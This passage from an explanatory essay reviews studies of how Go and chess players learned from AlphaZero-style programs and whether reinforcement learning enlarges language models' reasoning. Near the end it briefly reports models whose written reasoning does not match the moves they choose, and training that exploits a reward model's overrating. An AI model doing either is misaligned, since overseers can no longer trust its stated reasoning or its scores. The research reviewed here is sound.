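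AlphaZero's sacrifices were newer to engines than to people. Traditional engines also sacrificed material when their search found a return, or when their handwritten formulas gave enough weight to things like mobility. Sadler, whom Silver and colleagues quote, says such engines "can drift" in positions without a calculable solution. Human players had long sacrificed for less tangible benefits. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, said that AlphaZero's dynamic style was much like his own, and Nielsen recalls that the Anti-Moscow Gambit was already fashionable in 2007. AlphaZero added an earlier advance of the rook pawn and remarkable patience.

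### Carlsen's two kinds of borrowing

One of the things Carlsen took from AlphaZero was a specific move. In a game against Wesley So, he offered a pawn on the tenth move, exactly as AlphaZero had in a training game. The experimenters had started that training game from a position after Black's ninth move, so AlphaZero had not chosen the opening. A player can memorize such a move and use it without understanding why it works.

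Carlsen also borrowed a more general idea. Sadler and Regan found that AlphaZero seems to give more weight than traditional engines do to the number of squares available to its king. Against Levon Aronian, Carlsen reached a position where White had always castled on the king's side, behind a row of pawns. He had no AlphaZero game to copy there, but he applied the idea by castling on the other side. His king was more exposed but had four squares to move to, compared with two for Black's king. Nielsen thinks AlphaZero might have rated the move favorably, but does not claim that it was better than the usual one. Aronian held the draw. Carlsen made a similar choice against Fabiano Caruana.

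Carlsen said in 2019 that he had become a very different player, and credited AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov. Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tested such claims statistically by comparing play before and after AlphaZero appeared. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), at least the player with the highest rating in history (Carlsen) learned and adopted its new ideas. They write only that others "may have" done the same. Evidence about one player is a narrow basis for a causal claim, especially when he was also learning from other people.

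The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote the post, accepts that AlphaZero contributed new ideas but thinks they explain little of the improvement in chess. He gives more credit to the internet for finding talented players and to ordinary engines for improving players' endgames. He also notes that weak players had always liked to push their rook pawns, though perhaps for the wrong reasons.

### Whether Go professionals learned reasons or copied moves

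Researchers have much more data for Go. They usually have a strong program estimate the winning chances after a professional's move and after the program's own top choice. The difference measures the quality of the professional's move.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, applied this method to 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between 2014 and early 2020. On average, a player's move gave a chance of winning 3.52 percentage points lower than the move chosen by Leela Zero, an open-source program. This gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, when players could see the moves it had made. It shrank markedly after Leela Zero's release in October 2017, when players could run the program themselves and see its candidate moves, their ratings and the predicted continuations.

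South Korean professionals doing mandatory military service were a comparison group. They had little access to the programs, and their play showed no such improvement. They could also play in at most about one tournament a month, so access to Leela Zero was not the only difference between them and other professionals.

The researchers conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning rather than its moves alone. The timing also counts against the view of Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaZero's developers, who in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the human improvement to the creative moves of superhuman programs. But "reasoning" overstates what Leela Zero displays, which is a list of moves and their winning chances. These are further answers, and as Choi and colleagues observe, such programs don't explain why one choice is better than another. The release also let players get answers about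 any position, including their own mistakes. They may have benefited from having many more answers, or from working out the reasons behind them.

Choi and colleagues studied the first 30 moves of 24,973 major Go games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when an update made the program Leela stronger than any professional, players' moves gave them a winning chance that was on average 2.47 percentage points lower than the best available move would have. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players also picked a program's first choice more often, and the number of moves that lowered the winning chance by at least ten points fell by about a third. Players under 27 gained more than older players, by 0.203 points over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180.

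We would expect that decline if players had mostly memorized openings. Choi and colleagues offer another explanation, that advice helps most at the start because the position is hardest to assess then. They also found no improvement after the release of Crazy Stone in 2015, which suggests that players need a stronger program to learn from, not just one they can practice against at any time.

### Five tests for memorization

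In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play had changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo. They also recorded the first novel move in each game, meaning the move at which its sequence differed from all earlier games. If the first nine moves had been played before in that order but the first ten had not, the tenth was the novel move. This move tended to come earlier after the programs appeared.

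The quality of these novel moves changed more than you would expect from their timing. The table gives the researchers' estimates of that quality, in percentage points of winning chance, compared with familiar moves before AI.

| Type of move | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Players used to lose about 0.6 points by leaving a known sequence, but later they lost only about 0.1. They had apparently become better at choosing a move when the known sequence ended. Novelty itself did not explain the improvement, because novel moves, though they improved most, were still slightly worse on average than familiar ones.

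The researchers then tested whether memorization could explain the results.

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and the remaining moves had still improved.
- Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21.
- Players replied better after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line.
- Novel moves came earlier even when only those that differed from KataGo's choice were counted.
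- The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's own games to the historical record.

Together, these results make it very unlikely that professionals only memorized whole openings. They are weaker evidence against memorizing parts of the board, because a corner sequence is just as useful when the other three corners are new. Players could also have memorized a program's second choices, or its replies to common mistakes. The 600,000 added moves equal only 10,000 games of 60 moves, a small sample of what professionals could have seen at home.

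In the 2021 data, Shin and colleagues found improvement in each player's first 50 moves, which extend to about move 100 of the game, well after the point where nearly every board position is new. They found no improvement in each player's moves 51 to 140, where fights often depend on exact calculation and general ideas about walls and corners would matter less. These results are therefore consistent with players having learned either new concepts or many local patterns.

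### Signs of copying in the longer record

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measured "strategic tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the outcome in one area of the board depends on what happens in many others. KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. The study calculated how strongly these predictions vary together across the board, and used the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix as the measure of tension. Since the arrival of AI, professionals have maintained more tension, which brings their games closer to those of the engines.

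Memorizing a corner sequence would not obviously have this effect, so the result is some evidence of a more general change. But more tension does not always mean better play. Beginners' games have more of it than experts' games, because beginners get into chaotic local fights. The measure uses KataGo's predictions, so it may also partly reflect how good those predictions are for a given style.

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) casts more doubt on lasting change. Professionals at first left known openings earlier and more often, but compared with four centuries of recorded games, the disruption was modest and brief. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Other researchers have found that players converged on fewer patterns after AI, and that professional openings stabilised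 after a period of rapid change. We would expect this if players were adopting the programs' preferred sequences as a new standard, but it might also happen if they had all understood the same good idea.

### What human learning can reveal about the network

Players' improvement in new positions suggests that the programs' moves follow some general pattern that people can learn. If the programs had found only isolated answers, players would improve only where they could repeat them. The improvement somewhat favours the new-concepts view, because a network that had formed general features would produce moves that follow such a pattern.

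But a student can learn a concept that the teacher does not hold. If Block's lookup table contained perfect answers for Go, a professional could study thousands of its early invasions and conclude that walls are worth less than everyone had thought. That conclusion would apply to new games, even though the table contained only moves. The regularity is in the game, and people can find it by studying any source of good enough answers. So we cannot tell whether a professional learned from what Leela Zero's network had understood or from what its search had found.

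Better feedback could also have improved play without any new strategic ideas. Before the programs, players reviewed their games together and argued about which moves had been mistakes. Shin Jin-seo, who was ranked first in the world in 2020, told an interviewer that the programs had made such discussions almost meaningless, because they show at once how much each move weakens a player's position. A player who stops making an old mistake plays better in many new positions, even if everyone already knew the principle that the mistake violated.

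Researchers also used the programs to grade players' moves. A player who adopts the moves Leela Zero rates highly will score better when Leela Zero is used for the grading, whether or not those moves are better. The programs are so much stronger than people that most of the gain is probably real. Choi and colleagues also found that younger players began to win more often against older ones, so their better scores did correspond to better results.

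### A master's intuition

Human experts also turn calculation into recognition. A student works out with effort that a certain bishop ending is a draw and years later sees it at a glance. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, found that grandmasters chose better moves than somewhat weaker experts without searching much more. Silver and colleagues estimate that a grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, compared with tens of millions for a traditional engine, so grandmasters must rely mostly on recognition.

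In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed several times as many pieces correctly as a beginner when the position came from a real game, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random. Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. This is close to a stored-answers view of human skill, with the same weakness on unfamiliar boards, yet we do not usually describe a master as only a faster beginner.

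A beginner with an hour to think will often choose a worse move than a master finds in five seconds, and might not find the right one in a week. The master's intuition is better than the beginner's calculation, but it may only be faster than the master's own analysis from years ago, if it reaches the same conclusion. Both descriptions can be true of the same move because they compare it with different searches. Whether a raw network is smarter or only faster likewise depends on whether we compare it with the weak search that began its training or the strong one that finished it.

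Recognition also makes later calculation more effective. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a model of search to people's choices in a board game where players try to get four pieces in a row. They found that stronger players planned further ahead. One plausible reason is that a player who recognises bad moves at once has more time to follow the good ones. AlphaZero's network improves its search in much the same way. We call a master's intuition better partly because it helps the master calculate, and the master can use calculation to check it before moving.

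## The same question in language models trained to reason

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a mathematics problem, it can write a chain of reasoning before its answer. It picks each token partly at random, so it writes a different chain on each attempt. Developers use this variation in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several chains for each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the chains with correct answers more likely.

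Sampling many chains of reasoning and keeping the successful ones is a crude search. Training builds the results of this search into the model, much as AlphaZero's training does, and the trained model then often succeeds at its first attempt where the original needed many. The training may only have made the original's rare successes common, or it may have enabled the model to solve problems that the original could not have solved by sampling more.

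### Success within k attempts

Researchers compare the two models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 samples on average, then p = 0.001, and its chance of solving the problem within 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If training raises p to 0.9, a user gets the answer on the first try 90% of the time. The original would probably have found it too, given enough tries and a checker to pick it out, so the training has reduced the number of samples needed. If p is zero, pass@k is zero for every k, and training has no correct chain of reasoning to make more likely.

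In practice nobody knows p. Researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four samples of which one is correct, there are six possible pairs, and three of them contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

An estimate of zero doesn't prove that p is zero. A problem with p = 0.001 produces no correct answer in 256 samples about 77% of the time. Even tokens picked at random would eventually produce a correct solution, which is the equivalence argument again. The comparison is therefore only informative when k is a practical number of samples to draw.

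### What the original models could already solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models performed in mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after such training. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained models did better on a single attempt. As the number of attempts per problem rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

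The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
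| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the model was about two and a half times as likely to solve a new problem on its first attempt, but its pass@256 had hardly changed, so the gain was almost entirely in needing fewer attempts. By step 450, pass@256 on the new problems had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. By then the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, and its first attempts were improving much faster on those problems than on new ones. Some of the loss may come from training for too long on a small set of problems.

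Individual problems show the same pattern. In the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, an original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In one part of a programming test, the trained model solved 20 problems, and the original solved all but one of them.

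The original model might have reached some answers by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for five of the six problems. The sample is small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, since a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

A model trained on chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better at every k than it had before that training. This kind of training, called distillation, can bring in reasoning from outside, whereas a model that learns only from its own samples has to find that reasoning first.

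### Longer training and more samples

Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon and had often covered only one subject. They trained a small model for thousands of steps on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the original model had failed to solve in any attempt. However, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

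Prolonged training can also stall. *BroRL* (2025) attributes this to too few samples per problem, and reports that a stagnant model improved again when given more. This is plausible because, for a problem with p = 0.001, eight samples contain a correct answer only 0.8% of the time, while 500 samples contain one 39% of the time. Yue and colleagues had tried 32 samples, which helped a little, though the original model still overtook the trained one at large k. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science problems, describes a training plan that uses both remedies, with a long phase followed by one with more samples.

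Training changes the model that draws the next samples, as it does in AlphaZero, whereas drawing more samples from the original model would only uncover what it could already do. A problem that the original solves once in ten million attempts might become solvable once in a thousand after the model has practised on easier ones, and training can then reinforce the correct solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for arranging problems with this in mind, because problems just beyond a model's reach give ordinary training nothing to reinforce.

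### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues object to pass@k itself because it counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but counts a sample only if its chain of reasoning is also sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by a method called DAPO. The original model caught up with the trained one on pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, even at 1,024 samples. The 2025 exam is the better test because it appeared after the original model's training data was collected.

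The trained model's lead was much less apparent on two easier sets of problems, which the original model could soon solve with sound reasoning, and it had no lead on Minerva. The AIME problem sets contain only 30 problems each. Another language model judged the chains of reasoning, and it might favour the trained model's style of writing. Wen and colleagues had it judge each chain several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

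They also explain how a checker that sees only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a share s of the chains is sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer with probability α and unsound ones with a lower probability β. The training method scores each chain by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the standard deviation σ. With many samples, the average scores approach

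sound chains: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ
unsound chains: −s(α − β) / σ

If 20% of a model's reasoning chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%, then sound chains score +1.46 on average and unsound ones −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning without inspecting it. But if no chains are sound, training has none to favour. The argument explains how sound reasoning becomes more common, which is compatible with everything Yue and colleagues found.

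Unsound chains of reasoning can also survive training. In the researchers' own training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether the reasoning affects the answer by cutting chains short at successive points and measuring how much the predicted answer changes. It concludes that rewarding answers alone is not enough to make a model's answers depend on its written reasoning.

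### A few decisive tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of 2026, traces most of the improvement to a small share of tokens. The researchers used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 120 AIME problems. They had the original model write the solutions, but wherever the trained model's most likely next token differed from the original's, they inserted the trained model's token. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement in first-attempt accuracy.

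The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the original model to do the same recovered 35% of the improvement. Imitating the trained model's other habits by rule lowered accuracy. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking a step, but forcing that word wherever a fixed pattern occurred reduced accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. The trained model had evidently learned where to pause and what to write next, which the rule did not capture.

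| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Original with the trained model's choices inserted | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows repeat the result of Yue and colleagues with a newer model. The third suggests that the trained model's own pass@256 understates how good its choices are, because training also made its answers less varied. The third row's lead of 6.1 points over the trained model is unlikely to be chance, though its lead of 5.9 points over the original might be. Zhang and colleagues add that this does not prove that training created solutions the original could never have produced.

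In AlphaZero's terms, the trained model has learned a better policy, and it works best inside a process that still explores. Miłosz and colleagues' chess network likewise improved mainly by learning to prefer moves it had already ranked second.

### Combining skills

Training could still do more than reduce the number of samples needed if skills learned on easy problems combine on hard ones. Suppose a solution needs 20 good choices in a row, and the original model makes each with probability 0.1. Its chance of success is 10^−20, too low for any feasible amount of sampling to find the solution. But if easier problems need only one of these choices each, the original model solves those one time in ten. That gives training plenty of successes to reinforce, and it might raise each probability to 0.9. The trained model would then find the long solution with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, so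 it could produce an answer that was practically out of reach before.

Experimental results differ on how readily models combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each one but nearly always failed problems that required combining two. In most cases, accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, got a more encouraging result with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The trained model solved puzzles with more numbers than it had practised on. It also succeeded with tree shapes absent from its training, which a store of finished answers would not explain. It learned trees that split the work evenly before long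 lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes stayed difficult.

Training on short chains of problems seems to help models solve longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%.

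But the first examples may have to come from outside reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen worked examples of two-part problems then learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement. Models that had mastered only the separate parts did not improve, perhaps because they too rarely completed all the parts and earned a reward. *Select and Improve* notes that an earlier study found the opposite, that reinforcement could teach models to combine skills they already had. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined tasks because what models learn from them transfers to the single skills, while practicing single skills may not be enough to learn the combinations.

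### Where the dispute stands

Yue and colleagues' measurement has held up under the conditions they studied: fairly short training, open models of modest size, and scoring by final answers. Under those conditions, most of the benefit is needing fewer samples. Their broader suggestion, that the original model's abilities limit what such training can achieve, has become harder to defend. Trained models have succeeded on longer combinations than any in training, which we would not expect if the suggestion were right. However, some of these successes come from artificial tasks, and most of the studies did not sample the original model thousands of times to check whether it could have succeeded without the training.

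Another reason for caution is that most published experiments use models with at most 32 billion parameters, because the training is expensive. Leading companies train much larger models for longer, but they rarely release the original versions, so outsiders cannot run the same comparison on them.

### Reasoning without written steps

A trained language model still writes out its reasoning, so it resembles AlphaZero with a short search more than the raw network. A model that has to answer immediately is a closer parallel to the raw network.

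Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to multiply with all the intermediate steps written out, then gradually deleted the steps until only the answer was left. The model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, while a model trained on answers alone failed beyond four digits. Deng's model still wrote the answer digit by digit, so it had one pass through the network for each digit. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the final answers of slower methods, such as rephrasing a question before answering it. This worked for several methods but not for step-by-step mathematics. Some kinds of written reasoning evidently fit into fewer passes more easily than others.

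Ryan Greenblatt measured what large commercial models can do without writing any reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, he tested them on 3,000 generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, and on 907 fairly easy competition problems from American middle schools and Hungarian high schools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better when the prompt repeated the problem several times. With five repeats, it solved 38% of the problems rated as difficult as one of his examples. In a companion post of December 2025, he estimated that the same model could solve half of the problems that take a strong student about three and a half minutes, and that the length of problem models could solve at this rate had been doubling roughly every nine months. The times for people were a model's estimates, and newer models have appeared since.

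Repeating the problem gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel but does not add layers, so the longest sequence of dependent steps stays the same. A benefit from repetition would fit a network that works on several parts of a problem at once. The change in wording might also have helped for some unrelated reason, since language models are sensitive to a prompt's phrasing. Either way, the scores do not show whether the ability came from training on written reasoning or from the original text.

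### A language model trained to reason about chess

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason about chess. They first trained it on examples, most of them made with a chess engine, and then rewarded it for good answers. One set of examples gave the engine's best move with no explanation, while another gave its best line of four to six half-moves, followed by the expected change in evaluation.

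Both versions ended up about equally strong, but they wrote very different reasoning. The model trained on best lines usually chose the move its reasoning supported. After reinforcement, the model trained on single moves often chose a reasonable move that had little to do with its reasoning. Another language model judged how well the reasoning and moves matched. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model trained on single moves may have been justifying a move it had "already decided".

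That model seems to choose its moves as a raw network would and to add its reasoning as commentary. Reinforcement improved its moves while its reasoning became less consistent with them, and longer answers do not explain the gain, so some of the improvement was probably in the network's immediate judgement. If so, rewarding a model for its answers can improve what it does without reasoning, even when the training was meant to improve the reasoning. Cutting its chains of reasoning short, as in the study of outcome rewards, would show how much its moves depend on the written reasoning.

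The researchers also tried to teach search directly, with examples that described in words how an engine follows lines and discards bad ones, but this worked poorly. After brief training on such examples, a smaller model could predict 71% of the tokens with near certainty, compared with 24% for the best lines, because most of the text was stock phrases. The model had learned how a search is described, which is much easier than learning which lines are good.

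The best model beat gpt-oss-120b, a far larger open model, on several of the chess tests, but did badly in full games against OpenAI's o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect the model was weak in openings because its training concentrated on later stages of the game. They started from only one model, so others might respond differently to the same examples.

### How language models differ from game programs

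Unlike AlphaZero, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including many worked solutions, before it is trained to reason. Its first samples are already good enough to earn rewards, so the original model is much harder to beat than a search guided by AlphaZero's untrained network.

The human starting point also limits exploration. Yue and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible texts than possible games of Go, so most samples that differ greatly from the original model's usual output are nonsense and receive no reward. A language model chooses from more than 100,000 tokens at every step, and in ordinary training it samples from its own probabilities, without MCTS's push towards unlikely choices.

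In self-play, the opponent also improves along with the program, so the games stay difficult, while a fixed list of mathematics problems gets easier as training goes on. A chain of reasoning can also contain errors and still end in the right answer, whereas, as Wen and colleagues note, a legal move in Go is valid whatever led to it.

The rules of chess determine the result of every game, but a program can check only some of a language model's answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this kind of training as confined to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) observes that a program mostly cannot check whether an open-ended reply is helpful. Developers can score such replies with a second network trained on people's preferences. But that network only approximates what people want, and training can find replies that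 the network overrates, much as the attackers found rings that KataGo wrongly rated as safe.
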